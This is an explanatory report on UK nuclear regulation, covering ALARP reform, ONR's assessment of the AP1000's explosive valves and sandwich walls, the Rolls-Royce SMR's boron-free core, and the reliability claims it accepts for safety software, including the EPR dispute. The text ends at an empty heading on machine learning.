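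This culture could lead to over-design. A developer that doesn't know how much evidence will satisfy an inspector has reason to add a safety measure rather than argue for a year that it is unnecessary. Its analysts may also make cautious assumptions at every stage, until the calculation describes an accident far worse than any that is likely. If regulators accept the extra measure on one plant, it can become the good practice they expect on the next, and could then be hard to remove even if nobody ever justified it on its merits.

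The government's main example, ONR's public dose target of 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year, relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. If 0.02 mSv corresponds to a one-in-a-million chance of death, the boundary of the broadly acceptable region, each millisievert carries a risk of about 1 in 20,000. On the same assumption, the average British dose of 2.6 mSv carries a yearly risk of about 1 in 7,700.

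Suppose 1,000 neighbours of a reactor would each receive 0.1 mSv a year, and a £20 million filter would cut this to 0.02 mSv. The filter would prevent 0.004 deaths a year, or about a quarter of a death over 60 years. At HSE's current value of £2,264,000 per death prevented, that is worth about £540,000. Even with a disproportion factor of ten, the operator would have to spend at most £5.4 million, so it could refuse the filter.

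The existing ALARP test would therefore already reject some of the upgrades that ministers complain about. It would not reject a filter that regulators have come to regard as relevant good practice, which they expect even where the risk is low. If companies install upgrades needlessly, the cause is more likely to be how they and their inspectors apply the test, or how a measure came to count as good practice. A new legal definition of "grossly disproportionate" may not change either of these.

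The government also asked its expert panel on risk to consider a more radical change, under which ONR would treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were compelling reasons not to. This would end many arguments sooner, but decisions would depend more on the calculated risk, which may be one of the least certain parts of a novel reactor's safety case. If the estimate were too optimistic, a cheap precaution could be left out.

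The government also wants ONR to be able to consider national security, climate and economic growth. A new Nuclear Commission would settle disputes between regulators. Until it exists, ONR acts as the lead regulator and single point of contact. Ministers promised to implement all the reforms by the end of 2027, subject to legislation. But under their detailed plan, the Commission would be fully working only by summer 2028, and ONR's merger with the defence nuclear regulator would be finished by the end of that year.

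### How the regulators replied

ONR welcomed the Taskforce's findings in 2025 and the government's response in 2026, and said that it had worked closely with the Taskforce throughout. It also helped to write *Ways of Working*, the principles on ALARP and best available techniques that the UK government published in the same month as the Taskforce's report. The principles create no new requirements. The overarching one is about weighing all the relevant risks and benefits together, and nine others support it.

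The principles respond to a complaint from industry that it is hard to know when "enough evidence is enough". The effort put into a demonstration should be proportionate to the risk. Less evidence should be needed if the possible harm would be hard to distinguish from everyday risks. An order-of-magnitude estimate or a judgement can sometimes replace a detailed analysis. Regulators should keep to positions they have already agreed unless circumstances change, and should remember that a cautious calculation is not the same as the actual risk of harm. ONR may also let a dutyholder past a hold point without full compliance.

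Most of this helps developers who repeat something familiar. For novel or high-risk situations, the same document says that good practice may only be a starting point for more detailed work. A company that copies an accepted cooling system can now point to an agreed principle when an inspector asks for another study, but one developing a new kind of cooling system must still produce the study. *Ways of Working* does not specify how much evidence will be enough.

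ONR is also revising its Safety Assessment Principles, which guide inspectors when they judge a safety case. ONR does not intend them as design rules or ask applicants to compare their case with each one. Under the government's March timetable, ONR would consult on the revision in summer 2026 and publish the result in December. The review covers structural integrity, software reliability, earthquake analysis and some of the numerical targets, including those for radiation doses to workers and the public.

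The revised guidance is also meant to make clear that dutyholders are responsible for identifying relevant good practice, and that they can take it from other high-hazard industries. When there is no nuclear standard, the developer of a novel reactor may be able to use one from the chemical or aerospace industry, but would still have to show that it suits a reactor.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency reported their progress on reforms to the Chancellor in September 2026 (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). ONR had published revised guidance on safety cases and set up a group to resolve disagreements between regulators sooner. It was making the Generic Design Assessment more flexible and working towards regulating several reactors of the same type as a fleet. The Environment Agency supported the reforms but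 warned that it would need enough nuclear experts to deliver them alongside its existing work.

### The evidence on cost

The government says that better coordination, copying of proven designs and more proportionate environmental permits could save hundreds of millions of pounds at the Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C power stations. It doesn't show how it calculated this figure or how much of the saving would come from a different approach to ALARP. The head of the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, called the reforms the most important thing Britain could do to cut costs and construction times, according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*. This is an opinion rather than an estimate, and the association's members would benefit from lighter regulation.

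Ministers also compare the present with the late 1950s and the 1960s, when Britain built 21 reactors in just under a decade. That was before the 1974 Act, but the comparison is weak evidence of the Act's effect because so much else about the industry has changed. Sizewell B, the last commercial reactor Britain completed, began running in 1995, and its builders had to meet the same ALARP duty.

The government also attributes the high costs to the 22-year gap between the start of Sizewell B and the start of work on Hinkley Point C, during which most of the skilled workforce retired, changed industry or went abroad. The country is now paying to retrain people and rebuild the supply chain, so part of the cost overrun would have occurred under any safety law.

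The GDA record also suggests that regulation is only one of several obstacles. Of the four designs that ONR has accepted, only the EPR has reached construction in Britain. Work on the site of Hinkley Point C, which uses the EPR, began about five years after the design completed its assessment. This does not refute the charge of over-design, because a design can pass on time with expensive features that nobody needed.

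The regulators have little cost evidence of their own. ONR says that late or poor submissions are the largest risk to completing a GDA, which puts much of the responsibility on the applicant. But it gives no figures for the delay each side has caused. Settling the matter would require a list of the design changes made for British regulators, with the cost of each and the reduction in risk it achieved. The government has agreed in principle that developers should publish estimates for environmental measures that could cost more than £500,000 and explain why each is proportionate. The same rule for safety measures would provide much of the missing evidence.

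## Evidence for reactor parts with no operating record

Designers can usually support a reactor's pumps and valves with decades of failure records from other plants. A new kind of part has no such records, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not reject it for that reason. ONR's Safety Assessment Principles allow a novel feature if the developer supports it with research, tests it before it enters service and monitors it afterwards, according to the mechanical engineering volume of ONR's *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor* (2017). ONR applied these conditions to the explosive valves and steel-and-concrete walls of Westinghouse's AP1000, and is now applying them to the Rolls-Royce SMR, which will run without boron dissolved in its cooling water.

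### Valves that open by explosion

Westinghouse designed the AP1000 to cool its core in an accident without pumps. A tank above the reactor holds nearly 2 million litres of water, which gravity drives down to the core, as World Nuclear News' *Final super modules in place at Summer 2* explains. The pressure in the reactor must first fall and the pipes must open, and both depend on twelve "squib" valves. Four 14-inch valves release the pressure, four 8-inch valves let in water from the tank, and four more 8-inch valves recirculate water collected in the containment building.

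In normal operation, a machined metal cap seals the pipe inside each valve. An electric current opens the valve by heating a thin wire, which ignites a small explosive charge called the initiator. The initiator sets off two larger charges in turn. Their gas snaps a bolt that holds up a piston, and the piston shoots down and shears off the cap. Nobody can test the valve in place, because a test would use up the charges and break the cap.

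The valve can fail in two ways. If it does not open, the core may lose its cooling. If it opens when the reactor is running at full pressure, it makes a large hole in the cooling circuit. Many precautions against one of these failures make the other more likely, and much of the argument between ONR and Westinghouse was about how to balance the two.

Westinghouse had considered eight types of valve and shortlisted the squib valve along with two gate valves, one driven by a motor and one by compressed air. In 2011, ONR found insufficient evidence for the choice and the design and raised a GDA issue with seven actions. Westinghouse paused the assessment and resumed it in 2014.

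Britain had no nuclear standard for explosive parts, so ONR let Westinghouse use standards from other high-hazard industries, provided those industries used similar equipment for a similarly important safety purpose. Westinghouse chose a US military handbook for explosive devices on space vehicles and explained, section by section, what applied. It used nuclear valve standards for the mechanical parts.

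The two sets of standards were hard to combine. The aerospace handbook calls for tests on many explosive devices, whereas the nuclear method was written for mechanical valves and needs few samples. A spacecraft is also a very different environment from a reactor building. Westinghouse cited the reliability of earlier squibs, but its initiator differed from those designs. For example, it left out the binder that holds the explosive together, and an earlier NASA study had suggested that this might affect how the explosive ages. ONR accepted the historical figures only as a baseline for comparison with later results.

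Some of the missing good practice appeared while the assessment was paused. In 2012, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers added rules for explosive (squib) valves to its code for operating nuclear plants. Operators must take apart one valve of each size at least every two years and every valve within ten years. Regulators also agreed a common position on squib valves through the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (2018). ONR discussed the explosives and the testing with its US counterpart, but says that US acceptance of the valve did not influence its judgement.

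### What the tests showed

Westinghouse tested prototypes between 2006 and 2008 to check whether the idea worked. It then put each of the three valve designs through a sequence of tests that ended with a firing. The explosive parts received a gamma radiation dose equal to that from 60 years of normal operation plus a 72-hour accident, and a neutron dose equal to that from the eight years an actuator (the replaceable explosive unit) would spend in the reactor. Because a broken pipe could flood the 8-inch valves, Westinghouse also showed that they would fire after 72 hours under water. The tests revealed that a flawed bracket on the 14-inch valve had cracked the conduit around a cable, so Westinghouse changed the bracket.

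ONR was satisfied with the mechanical parts but found several weaknesses in the evidence for the explosive ones:

- Westinghouse had tested too few complete actuators and too few initiators, and had combined results from different manufacturing batches.
- It had aged samples artificially, but nobody had checked the method against samples that had aged naturally in these conditions.
- The ageing tests relied on a calculated operating temperature that nobody had confirmed by measurement.
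- The initiator's design and manufacturing process had changed after the tests, and the manufacturer had moved its equipment to another site.

Westinghouse claimed a probability of failure on demand of 5.8 in 10,000, or about 1 in 1,700, for each valve. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence by firing alone would take about 5,200 firings without a failure. Westinghouse proposed to remove and test 20% of the actuators at each refuelling, which is two or three from a plant with twelve. Ten such plants, refuelling every 18 months, would test about 16 actuators a year and would take more than 300 years to reach 5,200 firings.

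A developer can reduce the number of firings by testing for margin. Westinghouse used Bruceton testing to find the current that reliably fires the initiator. The tester lowers the current a step after each successful firing and raises it a step after each failure, so the results cluster around the current at which half the initiators fire. An analyst then extrapolates to a current at which, typically, 999 in 1,000 should fire. This takes far fewer samples than a direct count, but it relies on an assumption about how the probability of firing changes with current in a region with hardly any results.

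Radio transmitters and electrical equipment can induce stray currents in the firing cables. Westinghouse exposed a single 14-inch actuator to a range of electromagnetic conditions and confirmed that it neither fired nor stopped working. It did not measure the margin, so the induced current might have been well below the firing threshold or only just below it. The aerospace guidance calls for many more samples, and for any induced current to be at least 20 decibels below the highest level that will not fire the initiator, which means no more than a tenth of that current. British explosives guidance calls for 12 decibels, or about a quarter.

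Checking the valve could damage it, because an initiator that had received too little current to fire needed a higher current the next time. Westinghouse therefore disabled an automatic monitoring function that sent small currents through the circuit. It still allowed maintenance equipment to use up to 0.5 amps, fifty times the aerospace limit of 0.01 amps. ONR judged that this was not ALARP and left a future licensee to correct it.

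ONR closed the issue in March 2017, with six assessment findings for the licensee. These included new tests on actuators from the batch that a British plant would use, monitoring of temperature and radiation around the valves, and sample sizes large enough to support the claimed reliability. Deferring the tests made some sense because the existing stock of explosive was probably too small for a British plant. The manufacturer would have had to make a new batch, and further tests on the old one might not have applied to it.

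Waiting makes changes more expensive, even when the plant exists only on paper. Some of the 8-inch valves sit directly above others, so workers would have to lift out the upper valves to remove the lower ones. When an inspector questioned this layout, Westinghouse argued that moving the valves would cost too much in redesign and new analysis. ONR accepted the constraint, and Westinghouse found a way to maintain a lower valve on a cradle inside the room.

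### A safety device that could increase the risk

The aerospace handbook calls for a safe-arm device, a physical barrier in the chain of explosives that stops an accidental ignition from reaching the main charge. ONR said in 2011 that including one would be reasonable. Westinghouse left the device out and argued that the handbook was not directly applicable. ONR told Westinghouse that this argument was wrong and that Westinghouse had to justify the omission.

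The device would make the valve less likely to open accidentally, but it would also have to move out of the way whenever the valve was needed, and might fail to do so. To compare these risks, Westinghouse added the device to its probabilistic safety analysis and repeated the calculation with different assumptions about reliability. The device increased the calculated frequency of core damage in almost every case. It reduced the frequency only if it failed to open on fewer than one in 100,000 demands, which would make it nearly 60 times as reliable as the valve.

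ONR accepted the argument, partly because Westinghouse had added a "blocker" to the control system to prevent a software fault from arming the valves. This was a good use of probabilistic analysis because it compared two versions of the same plant, so an error in the frequency of pipe breaks, for example, would affect both. The result still depended on the reliability claimed for the control system, and ONR expects the licensee to revisit the decision if that claim changes.

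### Walls of steel and concrete

Many of the AP1000's walls have steel plates on the outside of the concrete, where an ordinary reinforced concrete wall has steel bars inside it. A factory makes the plates into a module, and the builders set it in place and fill it with concrete. One module for an American plant weighed about 82 tonnes when it was lifted into place, according to World Nuclear News' *Major module installed at Summer AP1000* (2014). The plates act as a mould for the wet concrete and then as its reinforcement. Westinghouse used these sandwich walls inside the containment building and around the spent fuel pool, and a similar wall for the shield building that surrounds the containment.

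The closest established good practice in Westinghouse's approach was ACI 349, an American code for nuclear structures of conventional concrete. It did not cover everything that matters in a sandwich wall, where the outer steel plates work with the concrete only if the connectors between them hold, and where a fire in the room heats the steel directly. Japan had published guidelines for the earthquake design of such walls in 2005. The civil engineering volume of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA close-out for the AP1000® reactor* (2017) records that the regulator consulted these guidelines and a Korean code for such walls. The task was therefore to fill the gaps in ACI 349 and check the result against the Japanese and Korean documents.

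The walls inside the plant were the subject of a regulatory issue at the end of the third of GDA's then four steps. ONR's next assessment left two GDA issues to resolve. Some of the problems were basic. Westinghouse's *Resolution Plan for GI-AP1000-CE-01* quotes ONR's complaint that the design was spread across many documents, from high-level descriptions to answers to individual queries. According to Westinghouse's *Resolution Plan for GI-AP1000-CE-02*, ONR also questioned whether the steel specified for the shield building's tie bars, which connect the two plates, met requirements.

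The harder questions were about strength. A load pushing against the face of a wall can make it fail in shear, as one part slides past another. The concrete resists some of this force, and steel across the thickness of the wall resists the rest. ONR wanted stricter criteria for how much the designer could rely on the concrete. Westinghouse lowered the limit on the concrete's contribution and specified extra steel wherever the load exceeded that limit. This made the design more conservative because it relied less on the concrete, whose strength is harder to predict than the steel's.

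An earthquake also pushes along the length of a wall while other loads act on it. Westinghouse repeated its calculations for this case using alternative codes. In *Further Justification of Novel Form of Structure*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asked for the ratio of demand to capacity for the shield building. A ratio of 0.8 would mean the calculated load was 80% of the wall's strength. Agreement between codes is useful evidence, though less so if they all rest on the same few experiments.

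ONR also required evidence on fire, sudden temperature changes and long-term reliability. For fire, Westinghouse supplied a finite element analysis, which divides the wall into small pieces and calculates how each heats up and deforms. ONR did not have all the expertise it needed, so it hired specialist contractors to examine the submissions.

ONR closed both issues in 2017. It found that the case generally met relevant good practice and had relatively minor technical deficiencies, and it left several findings for the detailed design. It concluded that the modules would "not lead to a significant reduction in nuclear safety". This is a comparison, presumably with conventional construction, and is weaker than a full ALARP demonstration. It also did not cover every load that the shield building might have to withstand, because deliberate aircraft impact and site-specific conditions were outside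 the scope of the two issues.

### A core without dissolved boron

The Office for Nuclear Regulation describes the 470-megawatt Rolls-Royce SMR in general terms as well-established technology whose innovation is modular construction. But the *GDA step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR fundamental assessment full report* calls the reactor's coolant chemistry novel. Most pressurised water reactors have boric acid dissolved in the coolant. Boron absorbs neutrons, so operators can control the reaction by changing the boron concentration as the fuel is used up. Because the acid lowers the water's pH, they also add an alkali to protect the metal.

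Removing the boron prevents accidents in which boron-free water enters the core, dilutes the boron and speeds up the reaction. The control rods and neutron-absorbing material in the fuel must then take over the boron's role, and rods that spend more time partly inserted can make the power uneven across the core. Sudden cooling can also be more of a problem. Colder water is denser and slows neutrons more effectively, which speeds up the reaction. In a conventional reactor, the denser water also carries more boron, which offsets some of this effect.

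The nearest good practice comes from the long record of pressurised water reactors that do use boron. Much of it still applies, including the methods for analysing pipe breaks and pump failures, but the limits and margins of a borated core do not. Boiling water reactors provide some precedent because they normally run without dissolved boron, but their cores behave differently and their operators can also control power by changing the flow of water through the core.

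At Step 2, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asked mainly for analysis and a credible plan to complete it. ONR reports that its fault studies inspector was content with how Rolls-Royce SMR had considered boron-free operation, but wanted more work on the core design. The inspector was confident that the company "may" be able to demonstrate an acceptable margin in the relevant faults. The company had also not given enough detail on the operating limits that would keep the reactor within the conditions it had analysed. ONR postponed its judgement on these limits to Step 3.

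The missing boron also has less obvious effects on accidents. After a pipe break, water collects in a sump at the bottom of the containment. If this water is acidic, more radioactive iodine can escape from it into the air, so many plants have a chemical system to keep it alkaline. Rolls-Royce SMR proposes to do without a dedicated system. The coolant will contain no boric acid in normal operation, but radiation and heat can also form acids from air and cable insulation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation wants a robust justification for omitting the system in Step 3.

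Some of the remaining evidence can come from commissioning. Before a reactor produces significant power, its operators can measure how strongly each group of control rods absorbs neutrons and how the reaction changes with temperature. They can repeat these measurements because, unlike tests of the squib valve, they don't destroy anything. Detectors inside the core would also show whether the power is distributed as predicted. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Rolls-Royce SMR had not assumed that its reactor would have such detectors, but it agreed to consider temporary ones.

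The project is proceeding before this evidence is available. Business News Wales' *Landmark Agreement Secures Next Step for Small Modular Reactors at Wylfa* reports that Great British Energy – Nuclear, a publicly owned company, has signed a contract with Rolls-Royce SMR to begin design work for a site at Wylfa in Wales. The final investment decision is still to come. If the later analysis showed too little margin, adding absorbing material to the fuel or reducing the power could increase it, but either change might make the reactor less economical.

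### Analysis when data are thin

ONR expects developers to validate a computer code by comparing its results with experiments or operating data from similar conditions. A code that predicts a borated core well still needs new comparisons before anyone relies on it for a core controlled mainly by rods. Westinghouse made its ageing tests of the squib valve more severe than the calculated temperature required, but it had not validated the calculation, and ONR pointed out that the size of the margin depended on whether the calculation was right.

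For "design basis" faults, which a plant must be able to withstand, the analyst makes conservative assumptions about initial conditions and equipment performance. ONR's principles set the usual threshold for these faults at about 1 in 100,000 a year for failures inside the plant. An analyst could abuse this threshold by estimating that a dangerous fault is slightly too rare to count, so ONR also wants to know what happens in faults just below that frequency.

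Westinghouse classed the accidental opening of a squib valve at full pressure as beyond the design basis, but still had to examine the consequences. It assumed that the blast would disable a neighbouring valve by tearing out its cables, that one of the emergency water lines would fail and that check valves near the tank would jam shut. A panel of experts convened by Westinghouse concluded that the plant could still shut down safely, and ONR's specialists accepted this. The plant's safety would therefore not drop suddenly even if Westinghouse had underestimated how often the valve would open by accident.

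The other main protection against a wrong estimate is defence in depth, which provides separate means to prevent a fault, control it if it happens and limit the release of radioactive material if control fails. These layers help only to the extent that they do not fail together. Two control systems could fire the squib valves, and Westinghouse added a third initiator to each actuator. But a single company made all the valves, and the same maintenance team might work on one after another. ONR thought the differences between the 8-inch designs provided only limited diversity.

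Three of the four 14-inch valves must open, but only one of the four 8-inch valves in each group needs to. The table shows the effect of a shared cause, using Westinghouse's claimed failure probability and assuming, for illustration, that one valve failure in 20 comes from a cause that disables all four valves in the group.

| Valves that must open | Chance of failure if all failures are independent | Chance of failure with the shared cause |
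|---|---|---|
| Three of four 14-inch valves | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| One of four 8-inch valves | 1 in 9 trillion | 1 in 34,000 |

If the valves fail from a shared cause, the 8-inch group is hardly more reliable than the 14-inch group, despite its spare valves. In its safety report, Westinghouse identified common-cause failure of the squib valves as a significant contributor to core damage. Simple precautions included giving the valve types different bolt patterns so that a worker cannot fit the wrong cap.

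### What a core-damage frequency can prove

A probabilistic safety analysis combines the frequency of each initiating fault with the chance that the protection against it fails. Adding up the sequences that damage the fuel gives the core-damage frequency. ONR's numerical targets go a step further, to radiation doses and deaths outside the plant, so the analyst also has to estimate how much radioactive material would escape. The 2014 edition of the Safety Assessment Principles includes these targets for accidents, as annual frequencies:

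| Outcome | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a particular person off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| An accident that could give someone off the site a dose above 1,000 millisieverts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| An accident that causes 100 or more deaths, immediately or later | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

ONR expects a new plant to meet at least the basic safety level. Once the risk is below the basic safety objective, inspectors normally stop pressing for improvements, although the ALARP duty still applies.

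A low calculated frequency may also be unreliable. Suppose that an accident requiring the 14-inch valves happens once in 1,000 years. With the shared cause in the earlier table, the valves contribute about 1 in 32 million a year to the frequency of core damage. If each valve is ten times as likely to fail as Westinghouse claimed, and one failure in five disables the whole group, that contribution rises to about 1 in 780,000 a year, more than 40 times as high. Ruling out the higher failure rate for a single valve would take about 500 firings without a failure, and even those firings would provide little evidence about mistakes that a maintenance team might make on all four valves.

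Operating experience cannot confirm the total core damage frequency. To be 95% confident that core damage occurs less than once per million reactor-years, the industry would need to run the same design for about 3 million reactor-years without core damage. All the world's power reactors together have accumulated roughly 20,000. A few years with accidents could still show that an estimate is far too optimistic.

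The calculation is more useful for finding weak points and comparing options, as with the safe-arm device. If one type of valve dominates the result, the developer knows where to add diversity or more testing. If a design looks acceptable only with the most favourable failure rate, ONR has a reason to ask for another layer of protection. Even these uses depend on what the analyst has included. Westinghouse used the AP1000's analysis to argue against the safe-arm device. In its review, ONR later required a future licensee to add to the analysis several ways a squib valve could open by accident.

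## Safety software whose failure rate cannot be calculated

A reactor's protection system compares measurements such as temperature and pressure with fixed limits and shuts the reactor down if any measurement passes its limit. In newer designs, computers do much of this work. An analyst can estimate how often the circuit boards will break from records of similar boards, but has no equivalent way to work out how often the software will fail.

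### Why a program has no failure rate of its own

A pump fails when a bearing wears or a seal cracks. Pumps of the same type fail at different times, so engineers can count the failures and calculate a rate. A program has no parts that wear. It fails because somebody made a mistake while specifying, designing or writing it, and every copy has contained that mistake from the start. The mistake has no effect until some combination of plant readings and stored values makes the computer run the faulty part of the program. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the regulator ONR's guide for inspectors, distinguishes these "systematic" failures from the mostly random failures of simple hardware.

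Suppose a reactor's safety program averages four pressure readings after discarding any that are out of range. The programmer forgot that all four might go out of range at once, in which case the program divides by zero and stops. The reactor could run for 20 years without this happening. But a large pipe break might cause it, and then the program would fail when the plant needed it. Spare copies wouldn't help, because copies that receive the same readings would all stop together.

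A fixed program can still have a probability of failure on demand, because the demands vary. If 1 demand in 5,000 triggers the fault, the probability is 1 in 5,000. This figure depends on the plant as well as the program, so the same software could be more reliable at one site than at another. Nobody can calculate it by adding up the failure rates of the parts, as they would for a pump, because a line of code has no failure rate.

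### A case with two legs

ONR's general rule for equipment without reliability data is to examine the technical issues thoroughly, review what regulators accepted in comparable circumstances, get an independent assessment if the equipment is complex, and reassess as knowledge improves. For software, ONR has turned this rule into a procedure with two "legs".

The first leg, production excellence, is how well the supplier made the system. The supplier has to follow current standards for safety software, run a modern quality management system and test every function. People who did not specify or design the system must check each phase of the work and test the finished product against its specification. After installation, the dutyholder runs the complete system on site before the plant goes into active commissioning. For a reactor's most important protection system, for example, this run lasts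 12 months.

In the second leg, independent confidence building, a team independent of the supplier checks the finished software, the process that produced it and the supplier's tests, preferably with different methods. One of the team's main tools is static analysis, which examines the code for errors without running it. For the most important systems, ONR also wants somebody to translate the machine code back into a readable form and compare it with the specification, in case the conversion from source code added something unwanted.

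A strong leg can reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both have to be sound. If the independent team finds many faults, the process that let them through probably let others through as well. The dutyholder therefore has to correct the faults, re-examine the whole production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. If the weakness is in the production process, the dutyholder must add work aimed at that particular weakness, and can't also count that work as independent confirmation.

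The legs are not completely independent, because both teams start from the same specification of what the system should do. If the specification omits a type of accident, the supplier may build a system that meets it but does not protect against that accident, and the independent team may confirm that the system meets the specification. ONR asks the independent team to check whether the specification is adequate, which reduces this risk but relies on somebody thinking of the missing accident.

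The procedure also depends on access to the source code. Many ordinary instruments now contain software, and their manufacturers may not want to hand over the code. ONR expects dutyholders to make reasonable efforts to get it for every computer-based system that matters to safety. If they cannot get it, they have to show that there was no reasonably practicable alternative.

### Caps on what anyone may claim

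ONR limits the reliability that a dutyholder may claim for a single computer-based system, however good the two legs are. The limit depends on the system's class, which reflects how important its function is to safety.

| Class of system | Claim ONR would accept initially, failures per demand | Best claim with stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1, most important | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
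| Class 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Class 3, least important | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

Without a robust justification, the dutyholder generally has to assume that the system will fail on 3 demands in 10. ONR is also wary of dutyholders who combine several weak systems to claim a low failure rate. If three systems that each fail on 3 demands in 10 were independent, all three would fail on only about 1 demand in 37, but it is hard to tell whether their software would fail on the same demand. ONR therefore expects the combined failure rate claimed for such minor systems in one accident sequence to be no lower than about 1 in 10.

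The 1 in 10,000 cap is a judgement about current methods, and ONR says better software engineering could one day change it. Some programs are probably more reliable than that, but their owners can't prove it well enough for a safety case.

### The dispute over the EPR

EDF and AREVA exceeded the cap when they submitted the EPR, the reactor now under construction at Hinkley Point C. They proposed a computer-based protection system with a second computer-based system as its backup, and claimed that the first would fail on 1 demand in 100,000 and the second on 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in a billion chance that both fail.

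In April 2009 HSE, which still regulated nuclear safety, objected in a letter to the two companies, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009). Inspectors thought the figures would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate" and warned that the problem could prevent the design from passing its assessment. The first figure was ten times better than the cap. The second was at the cap for a Class 1 system, but the equipment was only Class 2 or 3 and, as far as HSE knew, its makers had not followed the nuclear standards for protection systems.

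The multiplication was also doubtful, because it is valid only if the two systems fail independently. The same company had originally developed both, and they exchanged a lot of data. If 1 in 100 of the main system's failures also disabled the backup, the probability of both failing would be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times higher than claimed. Despite a good deal of research, ONR still regards it as an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems will not tend to fail on the same demands.

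HSE compared the design with Sizewell B, where the combined claim for the most frequent faults was 1 in 10 million. One of Sizewell B's two protection systems was computer-based, but the other used simple hardware. EDF and AREVA were claiming a hundred times greater reliability from two computer-based systems.

The companies' own sensitivity study suggested that credible reliability figures for the software would bring the calculated risk close to the basic safety levels or beyond them. The plant's apparent safety depended on software claims that nobody could support, so making the claims more modest was not enough and the companies had to change the plant.

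HSE suggested a backup that did not use computers. The EPR at Olkiluoto in Finland already had one, and HSE took this as a sign that it was reasonably practicable in Britain too. HSE did not estimate the cost in its letter, but the argument is still strong, because a company can hardly call a measure impracticable when another plant of the same design includes it.

HSE also worried about the connections between the systems. In Britain, a safety system could normally send information to less important systems but not receive instructions from them. The EPR's less important systems could send commands to the protection system, so a fault in one of them might interfere with a shutdown. HSE also wanted the operators to have displays and manual controls of the highest class.

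Regulators in France and Finland had similar concerns about their own versions of the reactor. That November, they issued a joint statement with HSE, which ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009) reproduces. As World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* (2009) reported, the three regulators said the original design "doesn't comply with the independence principle".

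By then, EDF and AREVA were already making concessions. HSE recorded in its Step 3 assessment that they had offered a non-computerised backup, one-way communication from the protection system, better displays and manual controls, and lower reliability claims. HSE closed the regulatory issue in November 2010 with some actions outstanding, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The companies had promised the backup before they fully designed it, so the regulator raised a separate GDA issue, ONR's *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required*. They had resolved it by the time the design passed in 2012.

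A simple hardware backup can be worth having even if it is no more reliable than a computer. Its failures are mostly random, so an analyst can estimate its failure rate from records of similar parts, and a programming error can't disable it. It could still fail along with the computers if both used the same sensor or if the designers had misunderstood the accident.

### How many tests would be enough

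Testers can measure a program's reliability directly, by giving it simulated emergencies and counting its failures. ONR calls this statistical testing and highly recommends it for computer-based safety systems. Manufacturers do not usually do it, so it tends to be part of the independent leg. In March 2011, EDF and AREVA added a section on the two legs to the EPR's safety report. According to EDF Energy (2012), that section covers statistical testing.

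The number of tests follows from a short calculation. Suppose a program fails on a proportion *p* of demands. It passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − *p*, and passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants this to be no more than some small residual doubt, α, so that a program as bad as *p* would be unlikely to get through. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to α and taking logarithms gives

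n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01. When *p* is small, the number of tests needed is about 4.6 divided by *p*, so a claim with *p* ten times smaller needs ten times as many tests.

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests for 50% confidence | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
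| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

All the tests have to succeed. To support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000, ONR quotes about 46,000 tests for a safety case, where it wants high confidence. It accepts about 7,000 for a probabilistic safety analysis, where 50% confidence may be appropriate.

The same formula gave the 5,200 firings for Westinghouse's squib valves, but a program, unlike an explosive valve, can be tested repeatedly. If each test takes ten minutes, one test rig would need about 320 days to run 46,050 tests. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 would take nearly nine years, and supporting the EPR's original claim of 1 in a billion would take about 88,000 years. Even with a thousand rigs, the EPR claim would take about 88 years.

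A good program can also fail the test. A program with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 demands, a tenth of the claimed rate, still has a 37% chance of failing at least once in 46,050 tests. The supplier must then correct the fault, and the tester must retest the new version. Strictly, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier successes were for the old version.

### What the formula assumes

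The tests have to represent real operating conditions. ONR wants testers to draw them at random, in proportion to how often each kind of demand will occur in the plant. Suppose 1 real demand in 1,000 is of a kind the testers never thought of, and the program fails on all of those. Its true failure probability is then at least 1 in 1,000, even if it passes a million tests. This problem is more fundamental than the time testing takes, because extra test rigs do nothing to solve it. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, testers have to know the plant's possible emergencies well enough that no more than about 1 real demand in 10,000 is of a kind they missed.

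The tests must also be independent. Each must start with the system in the same state, so that a value left in memory by one test can't affect the next. A thousand tests of nearly identical pipe breaks might exercise the program in only one way.

A person or another program, which software engineers call an "oracle", has to decide whether each response was correct. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, the tester needs about 92,000 successes instead of 46,000. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal that kind. Judging a shutdown system's responses is fairly easy because the reactor either should have shut down or shouldn't have. Even so, ONR warns that creating an oracle can be difficult, and that much of the effort goes into specifying the tests and building the equipment to run them.

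Finally, the software and its configuration have to be the same in the test as in the plant. The method can produce a figure only for systems that act on demand, not for control systems that run continuously.

Because of these conditions, ONR uses testing to support the two legs but not to replace them. A long run of successful tests is good evidence about the situations tested, but reading the code can reveal a fault in a situation that nobody simulated.

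### Machine learning on nuclear sites

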